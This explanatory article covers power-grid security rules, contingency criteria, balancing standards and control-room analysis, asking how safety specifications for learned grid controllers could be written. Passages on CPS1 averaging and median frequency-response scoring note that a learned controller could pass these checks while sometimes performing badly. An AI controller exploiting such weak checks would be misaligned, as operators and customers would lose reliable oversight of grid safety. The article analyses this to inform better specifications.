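# Writing Safety Specifications for AI Grid Controllers in the Language of Power System Security

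## What does a grid balancing controller do, and what does "secure" mean?

An electric power grid links power stations, wind and solar farms, batteries and customers through a network of high-voltage lines. The organisations that run it, known as system operators, follow written security rules that require flows, voltages and frequency to stay within limits, both now and after any one of a list of equipment failures. A balancing controller adjusts generators, batteries or flexible demand so that supply keeps matching demand. Most balancing controllers in service follow fixed formulas that engineers wrote and can read. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation, and nobody can check that behaviour by reading the controller. This raises the question of whether engineers could write its safety rules in the form they already use for the grid. The answer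 depends on what the existing rules protect, and those rules follow closely from the physics.

### Why supply must match demand

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so the power customers draw must be delivered at the same moment. When power stations fall short, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of their spinning generators, which slow down. When there is a surplus, the generators speed up. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training reference from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for most of the continent, compares each interconnected grid to one large machine in which every generator turns in step. Frequency is the speed of that machine, measured in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), with a target of 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe.

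The grid corrects itself a little, because many electric motors draw less power as they slow. But NERC warns that this effect alone might restore the balance only at a very low frequency, after cascading outages or complete collapse.

Voltage and current have to stay within bounds, as well as frequency. In Europe the main rulebook is the System Operation Guideline, a 2017 EU regulation available on EUR-Lex. Under it, voltage on continental Europe's 300 to 400 kilovolt network should stay between 0.90 and 1.05 times its reference value in normal operation. Thermal limits cap the current through each line or transformer because current heats the equipment, though operators may permit an overload that is short and small enough to do no damage. The standard frequency range for continental Europe is 0.05 Hz either side of 50 Hz. After a large loss, the maximum deviation from 50 Hz is 0.8 Hz at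 the worst moment and 0.2 Hz once the frequency has settled.

Stability is a different sort of requirement because no single set of meter readings can confirm it. *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Kundur, Paserba and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the ability of a grid, from a given starting condition, to regain equilibrium after a disturbance with practically the whole system intact. The paper describes how rotor angle stability can fail. If one generator runs slightly ahead of another, it takes over part of the slower machine's load, and the extra load slows it down. Past a certain angle between the two rotors, however, further separation reduces the power transfer, so the machines move further apart and lose synchronism. Engineers usually check for this by studying the first 3 to 5 seconds after a severe fault. Voltage can also become unstable, falling progressively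 when the network cannot deliver the power that loads demand.

A grid in a given condition may be stable for one fault and unstable for another, so a claim of stability after a large disturbance always refers to a particular disturbance. *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues, 2021) extended the 2004 scheme to include fast power electronics, the equipment that connects batteries and solar farms. A balancing controller can adjust these devices faster than any others.

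### Security and adequacy

Adequacy is having enough capacity to supply demand, while power system security is the ability to withstand sudden disturbances, such as the loss of a line or generator, without breaching limits or losing supply. A grid can have either one without the other. A region with plenty of spare power stations is insecure if losing one line would overload the next, and a region that will be short of capacity in five years may be secure tonight. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) found that 13 of 23 assessment areas face resource adequacy challenges over the next ten years. This is an investment problem that no balancing controller can fix, although thin reserves leave a controller with fewer options.

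*On-Line Power System Security Analysis* (Balu, Bertram and colleagues, 1992) traces this idea of security to the aftermath of the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Before then, planners built grids strong enough to withstand any credible disturbance. The American Electric Power system was the extreme case. In 1974 five tornadoes knocked out fourteen of its extra-high-voltage lines and three major switching stations, and no customers lost power. Building to that standard became too expensive, and part of the responsibility moved from planners to operators, who had to keep a less robust grid safe hour by hour with some of its equipment always out for repair.

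In practice, a grid counts as secure if it would survive any one of a preselected list of credible disturbances, which engineers call contingencies. Balu and colleagues call this "a sometimes misleading label", since the result depends on who drew up the list and ignores how likely each event is. They would rather define security as the probability that the grid's operating point stays in an acceptable region, given the odds of equipment failures, weather and changes in demand. That definition is better in principle, but much harder to compute. It is also harder to audit, because two competent engineers can disagree about the odds. A list with limits gives a yes or no that anyone with the same model can reproduce, which makes it attractive for constraining a learned controller, although the result covers only the events on the list.

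### The layers of control

Balancing happens in layers, each slower than the one before. NERC gives rough time frames, which overlap.

Inertia acts first, over roughly the first 12 seconds. It is physics more than control. When a large generator trips, energy flows out of every remaining rotor to cover the gap, and the whole system slows. How fast it slows follows from one fact, that the energy in a spinning mass varies with the square of its speed. A 1% fall in frequency therefore releases about 2% of the stored energy or, the other way round, draining 2% of the energy costs 1% of the frequency. This gives the initial rate of change of frequency after a loss:

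rate = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × E)

Here f₀ is the frequency before the loss, ΔP the lost power and E the kinetic energy stored in the machines that remain connected. Take a 50 Hz grid with 100,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy that loses 1,000 MW. Each second the shortfall drains 1% of the store, so frequency falls by 0.5% per second:

50 × 1,000 / (2 × 100,000) = 0.25 Hz per second

The Guideline's figures for Great Britain, a grid small enough for such a loss to matter, include a maximum momentary deviation of 0.8 Hz. At a steady 0.25 Hz per second, frequency would reach that limit in 3.2 seconds, or in 1.6 seconds with half the stored energy. In practice, frequency falls less steeply as reserves start to respond and motors slow, so the real times would be longer. Inertia still matters because it gives these other responses time to act. Solar farms and batteries connect through inverters (electronic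 converters) and provide no inertia of their own, although they can imitate it, with varying success, by sensing frequency and responding.

Primary response comes next, starting within the first few seconds and lasting up to about a minute. Each participating generator has a governor, a device that measures frequency locally and changes the machine's output without waiting for instructions. Its sensitivity, called droop, is typically 5%, so a frequency error of 5%, or 3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, would call for the generator's full output. A 600 MW unit on that setting adds 20 MW for a drop of 0.1 Hz. For Great Britain, the 2017 text requires this kind of reserve to be fully active within 10 seconds, but given the 3.2 seconds above, most of the response has to be on its way long before that deadline. Primary response stops the fall and settles the frequency at a level below target.

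Secondary control brings frequency back to normal over roughly 1 to 10 minutes, mainly through a program called automatic generation control (AGC). The control centre receives measurements of frequency, generator output and power flows to neighbouring areas every two to six seconds. AGC uses them to calculate how far its own area is out of balance, then sends raise and lower signals or new set-points to the generators on regulating duty.

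The quantity it works from is area control error (ACE), in megawatts. Many grids contain several balancing areas that share one frequency, so frequency alone cannot tell an operator whose imbalance is to blame. ACE combines it with the flows across the area's borders:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency) − metering error

B is the area's frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz that approximates how much the area's generators and loads automatically respond when frequency changes. (The western North American grid adds a term for accumulated clock error.) In a NERC example, the bias is −50. The area is scheduled to import 300 MW but is importing 310, so the first term is −10. Frequency is 60.01 Hz, slightly above target, so the second term is +5. ACE is therefore −5 MW, and the area should generate 5 MW more even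 though frequency is high, because its 10 MW shortfall is larger than the 5 MW reduction needed from it to help lower frequency.

The bias term also stops areas from withdrawing the help they give one another. Suppose a neighbour loses a power station and frequency drops by 0.1 Hz. Governors in this area raise output by 50 MW, the bias term subtracts 50, and ACE stays at zero, so AGC leaves the extra power flowing. Without the bias term, ACE would be 50 MW and AGC would withdraw the extra power when the neighbour needed it. European operators use the same idea with the sign reversed, adding K × Δf to the deviation in exchange, where K is a positive number in megawatts per hertz.

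Tertiary control sits above AGC and works over about ten minutes to hours. It replaces used reserves and gets resources into place for the next failure. Alongside it, economic dispatch runs an optimisation every few minutes (five is common) that recalculates the cheapest output for each generator, then sends out new set-points. AGC makes its corrections around these set-points.

A learned balancing controller could in principle sit at any of these layers except inertia. The layer determines how long its mistakes can develop before a person could notice them. A poor dispatch decision may stand for minutes, while a battery controller that responds the wrong way to a falling frequency does its damage within the 3.2 seconds.

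### Operating states

Operators' shorthand for how close the grid is to trouble dates back to work at the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company in the 1960s. In *The Adaptive Reliability Control System*, Dy Liacco (1967) divided grid operation into three states. In the preventive state, his name for normal operation, the aim is to serve all customers at minimum cost. In an emergency, when equipment is beyond its ratings or frequency is falling, cost becomes secondary and the aim is to relieve the strain on the grid while serving as many customers as possible. In the restorative state, some customers have lost supply and the aim is to reconnect them quickly and safely. He chose "preventive" to stress that a grid in normal operation still needs active defence against what might happen next.

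Engineers later distinguished a condition in which every reading is within limits but the next failure would cause an emergency. Balu and colleagues call this the alert state, and they see the whole purpose of security assessment as telling it apart from the normal state. Article 18 of the System Operation Guideline puts this classification into law, with five states.

| State | Conditions under Article 18, abridged |
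|---|---|
| Normal | Voltages, flows and frequency are within limits, reserves are sufficient, and the grid would stay within limits after any listed contingency, counting available remedial actions |
| Alert | Voltages and flows are within limits, but reserves have been more than 20% short for over 30 minutes, or frequency has been off target too long, or at least one listed contingency would breach a limit despite remedial actions |
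| Emergency | The grid breaches a limit, or frequency is outside the alert criteria, or the operator has activated its system defence plan, or essential tools have been unavailable for over 30 minutes |
| Blackout | The operator's area has lost more than half its demand, or has had no voltage at all for at least three minutes |
| Restoration | The operator has begun its restoration plan from an emergency or blackout |

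For continental Europe, "too long" means more than 0.1 Hz off target for over 5 minutes, or more than 0.05 Hz for over 15. The legal drafting is looser than the numbers suggest. The conditions for the alert state run "and", "or", "or" with no brackets, and a programmer would have to ask which grouping the legislators meant. (The sensible reading, used in the table, is that voltages and flows must be within limits and any one of the other conditions must hold.)

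The N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single listed element, separates the normal state from the alert state. Because the criterion concerns losses that have not happened, two grids with identical meter readings can be in different states. Keeping frequency at exactly 50 Hz is therefore not enough for a balancing controller. It could do that and still push the grid from normal to alert, for example by using up the reserves or by loading a line so heavily that the loss of its neighbour would overload it.

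Under the condition about tools, losing the balancing system for more than half an hour is legally an emergency even if every line is well within its limits, because the essential tools include the facilities for load-frequency control. The condition covers only unavailability, so a controller that is running but sending bad commands would show up only through its effects on the grid.

### How much authority an AI has

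"AI in the control room" can refer to very different systems, and it is useful to distinguish them by what stands between the model's output and the equipment. At the lowest level, the AI forecasts quantities, such as tomorrow's wind output, that people and other software then use. At the second level, it advises an operator, who may carry out or ignore the action it proposes. At the third, it acts under supervision, sending commands itself while a person watches and can override it or switch it off. At the highest level, it acts alone, with nobody placed to intervene before its commands take effect.

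Human supervision becomes less effective as the control layers get faster. An operator can review a dispatch plan, but nobody can approve individual signals that go out every few seconds, let alone a battery's response to a frequency falling at 0.25 Hz per second. At those speeds a person can supervise the controller but can't check each command, so the controller is close to acting alone when a mistake does its harm quickly. Conventional AGC and governors already work like this. Dy Liacco thought it unavoidable because the requirements of speed and correctness together "practically rule out manual action". But he kept the operator in the top one of his three control levels, where a person working with a computer adjusts the settings and logic of the automatic levels below. A learned controller that keeps changing after deployment would take over part of that job too.

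System operators' own accounts suggest that present use is near the bottom of this scale. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, describes its use in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). By August 2025 it had deployed learned models that forecast how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible loads will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. It was also developing a tool to find the bad input data behind odd market prices, some of which had gone unnoticed for more than six months. It lists real-time advice to operators and faster security-constrained dispatch only as potential uses, and none of the deployed models it lists commands generators or batteries. The inventory is well over a year old, so it is better read as a minimum for the industry's use today.

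Slightly older evidence points the same way. In late 2022 and early 2023, CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators. The resulting brochure, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, highlights five applications for their maturity and the interest in them: renewable forecasting, dynamic security assessment, alarm handling, visual inspection and congestion management. The first four give people information. Congestion management comes closest to control, but the brochure generally presents AI as support for human decisions.

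PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, has been open about AI trials that it did not adopt. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that forecast power exchange with neighbouring grids. The model performed very well on some interfaces, but PJM dropped it because no dedicated staff could maintain it. Another project began with a storm in 2022, when PJM faced 16 transmission outages and 10 contingencies at once, although its procedures assume one contingency and one overloaded element at a time. Researchers built a method, partly based on machine learning, that calculates how much load to disconnect and offers alternative sets of feeders to cut. The method passed its tests, but PJM's internal view was that an operator would still have to verify each plan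 before it went out.

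## How are grid limits and contingency criteria written down?

When an operator verifies a plan like PJM's, the test is a set of written security rules. These rules sit in many documents and use a lot of local vocabulary, but most of them come down to five parts. A simple one, made up for illustration, might read:

- Starting condition: every line and generator is in service.
- Event: any one line trips.
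- Permitted response: generators may change their output, but nobody may disconnect customers.
- Limits that must hold afterwards: no remaining line carries more than its emergency rating, a higher limit that it can bear for a short time.
- Time allowed: within 15 minutes, every flow is back under its normal rating.

A contingency criterion can't be tested without a starting condition, because losing a line may be harmless on a mild night but harmful when a neighbouring line is out for repair. Leaving out the permitted response is worse, because a controller could then satisfy every limit by cutting power to a town.

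The N-1 criterion covers the rules for a single listed loss. Every rulebook below is based on it, and they differ mainly in what else they list and which responses they permit.

### The planning table

North American planners follow NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1), which took effect in July 2023. Every year they must simulate the future grid and plan how to correct any failure to meet the requirements in the standard's Table 1, which sorts events into eight categories.

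Customers inevitably lose power when their only supply line fails, and the standard accepts this loss for every category except P0. The last column below covers cuts beyond this loss.

| Category | Starting condition | Event | May the plan cut other load? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Normal | None | No |
| P1 | Normal | Loss of one generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device (which supports voltage) or pole of a DC line | No, with a narrow exception |
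| P2 | Normal | A line section opens without a fault, or a fault occurs on a busbar (where lines meet) or inside a circuit breaker | Line opening: no, with the same exception. Other faults: no above 300 kV, yes at or below it |
| P3 | One generator is out and operators have readjusted the grid | Any P1 event | No, with the same exception |
| P4 | Normal | A fault, plus a breaker that sticks closed | No above 300 kV, yes at or below it |
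| P5 | Normal | A fault, plus the failure of a protection component that has no backup | No above 300 kV, yes at or below it |
| P6 | One circuit, transformer, shunt device or DC pole is out and operators have readjusted the grid | Loss of another | Yes |
| P7 | Normal | Loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a DC line | Yes |

(In P2 and P4, the plan may cut load at any voltage if the faulted breaker ties two busbars together.) The narrow exception is capped at 75 MW in the United States, and planners can use it only after an open process with the people affected. If a cut planned for the coming year is 25 MW or more, or the event is above 300 kV, planners must also confirm that local regulators do not object.

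The limits that must hold after a contingency are much the same from P1 to P7. The grid must stay stable, failures must not cascade, and equipment must stay within its ratings. Under P1, no generator may lose synchronism. Under P2 to P7, a generator may do so only if the resulting power swings trip nothing except that unit and its direct connections. Planners may count on re-dispatching generators only if operators could finish before the equipment's short-term ratings run out.

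However, the standard requires "acceptable" voltages and damping of oscillations but leaves each planner to define the numerical limits. An engineer would have to collect these local values before turning the table into a machine-checkable specification.

The starting condition can matter more than the event. If two transmission circuits fail and operators had time to readjust the grid after the first failure, NERC classes the losses as a P6 event, and the plan must cope with them. If the second failure comes before any adjustment, the same losses are an extreme event, and the duty is much weaker. Planners must study the extreme events they expect to be most severe. If a simulation shows cascading, they must evaluate possible remedies but need not adopt any. The list of extreme events also includes the loss of a whole substation, the loss of a major gas pipeline, wildfires, a successful cyber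 attack, and the shutdown of several nuclear plants because of a problem in their similar designs.

The history of P5 is relevant to controllers. Protection systems detect a fault and open the breakers around it. If a component with no backup fails, the fault stays on the grid until slower or more distant protection clears it, often disconnecting healthy equipment as well. The previous version of P5 considered only a failed relay. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, had raised the wider problem of single points of failure in its Order No. 754, and NERC responded by extending P5 to cover relays, communications, the station's DC supply and the control circuits down to the coil that trips the breaker. Planners may leave out a communications system, DC supply or trip coil with no backup if a control centre monitors it and receives reports of its condition.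 This is sensible because a failure somebody notices is less dangerous than one that stays hidden until a fault occurs.

Most events in Table 1 involve the loss of equipment that carries power, but P5 and the stuck breaker in P4 involve the failure of equipment that is supposed to respond to a fault. They are the closest precedent in the table for treating the failure of a balancing controller as an event in its own right.

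The pending replacement, TPL-001-6, responds to a 2023 FERC order about solar farms, batteries and other resources that connect through inverters, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that it passed its final ballot on 23 July 2026 and went to NERC's board. Extreme heat and cold are covered by a separate standard with its own table of contingencies, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*.

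### Limits for tonight's grid

Planning rules apply to a grid that may not exist for years, but operators need limits for the grid they are running now. NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* (FAC-011-4) and *Establish and Communicate System Operating Limits* (FAC-014-3), both in force since April 2024, govern how operators get these limits. A reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, writes the method, and each transmission operator uses it to set the System Operating Limits (SOLs) for its own part of the network.

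*System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation by ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, gives the current definition, which covers all the equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits that operators use to assess the grid before and after a contingency.

Suppose a line carrying 950 MW has a normal rating of 1,000 MW, a four-hour emergency rating of 1,150 MW and a 15-minute rating of 1,250 MW. A computer study simulates the loss of each listed element in turn and shows that losing a neighbouring line would push the flow to 1,300 MW. Because this is above the highest emergency rating, the operator has a system operating limit (SOL) exceedance to deal with now, although nothing has failed. If the study had given 1,200 MW, the flow would have been within the 15-minute rating. The rule for the flow before any failure is tighter. A flow of 1,050 MW would be acceptable only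 if operators could bring it back under 1,000 MW within four hours.

The coordinator's list must include the loss of any single generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device or DC pole. It may also include other events, such as multiple failures, but NERC requires only that these cause no instability, cascading or uncontrolled separation that harms the wider grid. During these events, equipment may exceed its ratings as long as the damage does not spread.

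FAC-011 also restricts the response. Operators may plan to disconnect customers by hand only after making every other available adjustment. Stability limits may take account of remedial action schemes, which act automatically in preset ways, if the method describes how. The limits may not rely on the relays that automatically disconnect load when frequency or voltage falls too far, because those relays are the last defence and must be kept in reserve.

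An Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit (IROL) is an SOL whose breach could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages. The coordinator sets the limit and Tv, the longest it can be breached before the risk to the wider grid becomes unacceptable. Tv can be at most 30 minutes, according to the NERC definition in PS-Wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*, and the coordinator must set a shorter Tv where the risk would become unacceptable sooner.

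At least once a year, the coordinator must also send planners a record of each IROL and each stability limit. NERC requires the record to include the limit's value, the equipment critical to deriving it, the critical contingencies, the grid conditions it assumes, the kind of instability it guards against and, for an IROL, Tv. For an IROL, the record therefore contains four of the five parts, namely the starting condition, the event, the limit and the time. The fifth, the permitted response, has to come from the coordinator's method, so anyone who wants to hold a learned controller to an IROL needs both documents.

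### Balancing rules as formulas

NERC writes its balancing standards as arithmetic, so they look like the easiest to program, but two of them are scores over a long period rather than limits that must always hold.

NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* (BAL-001-2) has two tests and no contingency in either of them. The first is a score called CPS1, which must be at least 100% over every rolling 12 months:

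CPS1 = (2 − CF) × 100%

CF = average of [ACE / (−10B) × Δf] / ε²

Here Δf is the frequency error. The values of Δf, ACE and the frequency bias B are all one-minute averages. The constant ε is a target bound on frequency error, 0.018 Hz for the eastern grid and 0.030 Hz for Texas. A score of 100% means the average of the bracketed product equals ε².

Because of that product, an area earns credit when its error helps the rest of the grid. The area in the earlier ACE example has a bias of −50 and an ACE of −5 MW while frequency is 0.01 Hz high. The product is (−5/500) × 0.01 = −0.0001. If the area is on the eastern grid, dividing by 0.018² gives a CF of about −0.31, so that minute scores 231%. If frequency had been 0.01 Hz low, the same shortfall would have scored 169%.

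Averaging also lets good minutes offset bad ones. A minute with an ACE of −50 MW and frequency 0.03 Hz low scores about −726%, yet nine minutes with no error bring the average back above 100%. A controller could therefore pass the annual test comfortably despite occasionally performing very badly.

The second test catches errors that last. When frequency is low, the Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL) is:

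BAAL = −10B × (3ε)² / (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

For the same area, this allows an ACE down to −73 MW at 59.98 Hz, but only to −29 MW at 59.95 Hz. The limit tightens as frequency falls, and a matching formula applies when frequency is high. The area must not exceed its BAAL for more than 30 minutes in a row. The count restarts after a single minute back inside the limit, or after a minute in which fewer than half of the frequency samples are valid. The second condition is awkward if the controller and the meters can fail together.

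NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* (BAL-002-3) requires each balancing area to identify its most severe single contingency, the largest loss that any single event could cause, and to prepare at least that much reserve. After a reportable loss, the area must bring ACE back to zero, or to its earlier value if that was already negative. It has 15 minutes to do this, as Texas RE, which oversees the standards in Texas, notes in its account of the rule. An older version of the standard, which NERC described in a petition, then allowed a further 90 minutes to rebuild the reserve. Only losses above a certain size are reportable. NERC's 2015 draft of the *Disturbance Control Standard* set the threshold at 80% of the most severe single contingency or a fixed amount, such as 900 MW in the east, whichever was less.

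Suppose an area's most severe single contingency is 1,000 MW and its ACE is −20 MW when a 900 MW unit trips. ACE falls to −920 MW, and the area has 15 minutes to get it back to −20 MW. If a second unit, of 80 MW, trips eight minutes later, the target from then on drops to −100 MW. But if the second unit is 200 MW, the combined loss of 1,100 MW exceeds the most severe single contingency. The area must still use its reserves, but it no longer has to meet the recovery requirement.

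The fastest responses come under NERC's *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting* (BAL-003-2). For each interconnected grid, NERC picks a large loss and a maximum permitted frequency drop, then works out how much extra power the grid must supply for each 0.1 Hz:

obligation = (design loss − load that trips by arrangement) / maximum drop / 10

In the standard's own table, the western grid must withstand a 2,850 MW loss with a drop of at most 0.280 Hz, so it needs 2,850 / 0.280 / 10, or about 1,018 MW per 0.1 Hz. Texas has a design loss of 2,750 MW, but 1,209 MW of its load trips to help, and its maximum drop is 0.405 Hz. That gives 380 MW per 0.1 Hz. For 2025, NERC's *BAL-003-2 Frequency Response Obligation Allocation and Minimum Frequency Bias Settings* recommended 1,042 for the west and 455 for Texas. (NERC writes these as negative numbers, since power must rise when frequency falls.)

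Balancing areas share the obligation in proportion to their annual generation plus load. To score an area, NERC takes a set of real disturbances, divides the change in the area's net power export by the change in frequency for each one, and uses the median over the year. It measures the post-disturbance values roughly 20 to 52 seconds after the event. The median and this time window are reasonable for a fleet of conventional governors but much weaker as a check on a learned battery controller. Nearly half of the controller's responses could be poor without moving the median much, and a response that worsened the disturbance for the first five seconds could still score well if it had recovered by the twentieth.

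### Europe and Great Britain

The European System Operation Guideline sorts contingencies by cause as well as by number. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch, such as a line, or a single injection, such as a generator. An exceptional contingency is several losses at once from a common cause. An out-of-range contingency is several losses at once with no common cause, or any loss of generation larger than the reference incident, which is the imbalance operators use to size their fastest reserves (3,000 MW in continental Europe).

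Operators must guard against ordinary contingencies. They add an exceptional contingency to the list when weather or operating conditions make it much more likely, or when its impact would be high, and they leave out-of-range contingencies off. A storm can therefore change which contingencies operators must guard against, whereas the categories in Table 1 are fixed. Under the Guideline, operators also need not meet the N-1 criterion while they are switching equipment or are preparing and activating remedial actions. The same exemption applies when the consequences would stay local, unless a member state decides otherwise.

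Europe also has a purely statistical target. Frequency in continental Europe may be outside the 0.05 Hz standard range for at most 15,000 minutes a year, about 2.9% of the time. In 2025 it was outside that range for 13,922 minutes, according to the *LFC Annual Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

In Great Britain the operator works to the Security and Quality of Supply Standard. For flows and voltages, this also sets a fixed list of contingencies, but a longer one. The British standard requires operators to secure much of the main network against, for example, lightning taking out both circuits on one line of towers. In North American planning the same event is P7, and the plan may cut load. Under the Guideline it is exceptional, and may or may not be on the operator's list on a given night. The rules treat the same physical event differently because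 the people who wrote each one made their own judgement about likelihood and cost.

For frequency, Britain has gone further and written that judgement down. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a line north of London, and within two minutes the grid lost about 1,900 MW of generation while holding reserve for about 1,000 MW. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, at which relays begin to disconnect customers, and about 1.1 million customers lost power. Part of the loss came from small generators that tripped in response to the disturbance, which a list of single large units did not include.

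The operator now prepares a Frequency Risk and Control Report, which the regulator, Ofgem, must approve. The report estimates how often each event that could disturb frequency happens and how far frequency would move. These events include a large loss that also causes small generators to disconnect. The report then prices the available defences, such as holding more reserve, keeping more inertia on the grid or reducing the largest unit's output, and recommends which events are worth securing against.

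The report's 2023 edition recommended lowering the minimum inertia from 140,000 to 120,000 megawatt-seconds. By the formula for the initial rate of change, frequency would then fall at 0.375 Hz per second after a loss of 1,800 MW, instead of 0.32. The operator accepted the faster fall because it judged that the savings were worth more than the added risk. A fixed criterion would not have required anyone to make or publish that comparison.

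### Should the list be fixed?

Fixed lists still dominate more than thirty years after Balu and colleagues criticized them, partly because regulators can enforce them. Under NERC's recovery rule, an area that achieves 85% of the required recovery has committed a moderate violation, and an auditor can establish this from a single event. An auditor can't do the same for a promise that customers will lose power no more than once in 20 years, because an outage in year three could mean that the operator broke the promise or was just unlucky. An operator under pressure to save money can also lower an estimated probability more easily than it can remove an entry from a mandatory list.

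Advocates of risk-based criteria can reply that fixed lists also contain estimates of probability, but without the numbers. In Table 1, for example, P1 requires the grid to survive a fault on all three phases of a circuit, while P4 combines a stuck breaker only with the milder and more common fault on one phase. A three-phase fault with a stuck breaker is classed as an extreme event. P7 excludes circuits that share towers for a mile or less. These are judgements about likelihood, but without figures they cannot be checked against outage records.

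Fixed lists can also misdirect spending. Suppose a listed event happens once in 50 years and interrupts 100 MW of supply, while an unlisted combination of events happens once in 10 years, mostly in storms, and interrupts 1,000 MW. The expected loss from the unlisted combination is 50 times as large, yet a strict N-1 rule obliges the operator to pay for protection only against the listed event. FERC seems to have had a similar concern about the gap in the recovery rule. *Disturbance Control Standard* (2017), its order on an earlier version of that rule, directed NERC to study the risks of losses above the most severe single contingency.

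The risk-based approach is limited by its data. Independent failures of single lines are common enough to count, but the worst events are failures that share a cause, and few of those are on record. An estimate that treats them as independent can be wrong by orders of magnitude. A learned controller makes risk harder to estimate because it starts with no failure history, and each retraining may invalidate the history it has built up.

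The British arrangement, which uses a fixed list as the minimum and a risk assessment to decide what to add, is probably the better one. Risk assessment is most practical for frequency, where the megawatts lost and the system's inertia largely describe an event. It is harder for a network with thousands of lines, where there are far more combinations to estimate.

Both approaches still depend on predicting how the grid will respond. On 22 July 2026 a fault occurred on the network of Dominion, a utility in Virginia. Henry reports that protection cleared it as expected, but about 3,800 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid. That is more than the 3,209 MW loss of generation in NERC's table for the whole eastern grid, though losing load unbalances the grid in the opposite direction. Table 1 lists the loss of a major load centre as a separate extreme event, but here the loss followed from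 a fault that protection had handled correctly. A study that included this fault, or assigned it the right probability, could still have missed the outcome if its model left out how the data centres' own equipment would react.

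## How are the criteria checked and enforced today?

Operators check contingency criteria on a computer model of the grid, which they update throughout the day with live measurements. If the model is wrong, the result of the check can be wrong too, as happened with the data centres in Virginia.

Take two areas joined by three identical lines. Each line can carry 400 MW continuously and 500 MW for a limited time after a contingency. If one line trips, half of its flow moves to each of the other two.

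| Total transfer | Flow on each line now | Flow on each survivor if one line trips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW | 300 MW | 450 MW | Secure |
| 1,000 MW | 333 MW | 500 MW | Secure, with no margin |
| 1,050 MW | 350 MW | 525 MW | Within limits now, but insecure |
| 1,200 MW | 400 MW | 600 MW | At the limit now, and insecure |

The lines could carry 1,200 MW if only present flows mattered, but the N-1 limit is 1,000 MW. At 1,050 MW, every meter reading is comfortably within limits, yet the grid is in the alert state because losing one line would leave each remaining line 25 MW above its post-contingency rating.

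### One cycle in the control room

The cycle starts when equipment in each substation reports voltages, power flows and the positions of circuit breakers. The control centre collects these reports through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which also carries commands back to the equipment. Each round of collection takes from a few seconds to several minutes, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on a 2003 blackout.

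Raw readings are incomplete and never quite agree with one another. A program called a state estimator combines them with a model of the network and finds the set of voltages that fits them best, usually by least squares:

minimise the sum of [(meter reading − value the model implies) / typical error of that meter]²

Suppose the meters on the three lines read 349, 351 and 300 MW, and a separate meter reads 1,050 MW for the total. In the model the lines are identical, so they must carry equal flows. If all four meters are equally accurate, the best fit is 345.8 MW per line. The 300 MW reading is 46 MW from the fit, and every other reading is within 13 MW. The program rejects the 300 MW reading as faulty and refits the rest, which gives 350 MW per line.

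The estimator only works if its model correctly shows which lines are in service. If the model shows a tripped line as in service, good readings look like errors and the estimator may not find a solution.

With a solved estimate, the control centre can run contingency analysis, which simulates the listed failures one by one. For line outages, a quick screen uses a single formula:

flow on line l after losing line k = flow on l + LODF(l,k) × prior flow on k

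LODF is the line outage distribution factor, the share of line k's flow that moves to line l when line k goes out. In the example it is 0.5, so the flow on line l after the outage, at 1,050 MW, is 350 + 0.5 × 350 = 525 MW. Engineers calculate the factors from the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, using a simplified linear model called DC power flow. Predicting the flow on a line then takes one multiplication and one addition.

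The factors are valid only for the layout they were calculated from. Once one of the three lines is out, losing another would shift all of its flow to the last one, so the factor becomes 1. If the two remaining lines carried 300 MW each, a screen that still used 0.5 would predict 450 MW on the last line and pass the outage, but the line would carry 600 MW.

The linear model also leaves out voltage and reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and delivers no energy on average, but it still uses some of the line's capacity. At a transfer of 960 MW, the screen predicts 480 MW on each surviving line, which is within a thermal rating of 500 megavolt-amperes (MVA). If each line also had to carry 200 megavars of reactive power, its total loading would be √(480² + 200²), or 520 MVA, and it would be overloaded. The program therefore solves the full AC power flow for the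 outages that the screen ranks as severe. This is a set of nonlinear equations for every voltage and flow in the network, which the computer has to solve by repeated approximation.

Doing this for every credible outage after every possible action would be too slow, as Manoharan (2026) points out in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. But a faster screen can miss most of the dangerous outages. In Manoharan's tests on a stressed 1,354-bus network (a bus is a junction in the network model), the screen predicted no overload for 97% of a group of outages that all caused overloads in the full calculation. Manoharan proposes also running the full calculation on a random sample, which gives a statistical bound on how many unsafe outages the screen misses. A screen that has worked for years may have done so because operators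 kept the grid in familiar conditions, and a new controller might not keep it there.

Neither calculation tests stability. NERC's compliance guide *Real-time Assessment* (2017) notes that some operators run stability programs on live data. In some cases operators may instead study stability offline, use the result to set a megawatt cap on the flow over a group of lines, and compare the live flow with the cap. They then have to update the cap as conditions change, as they do with distribution factors.

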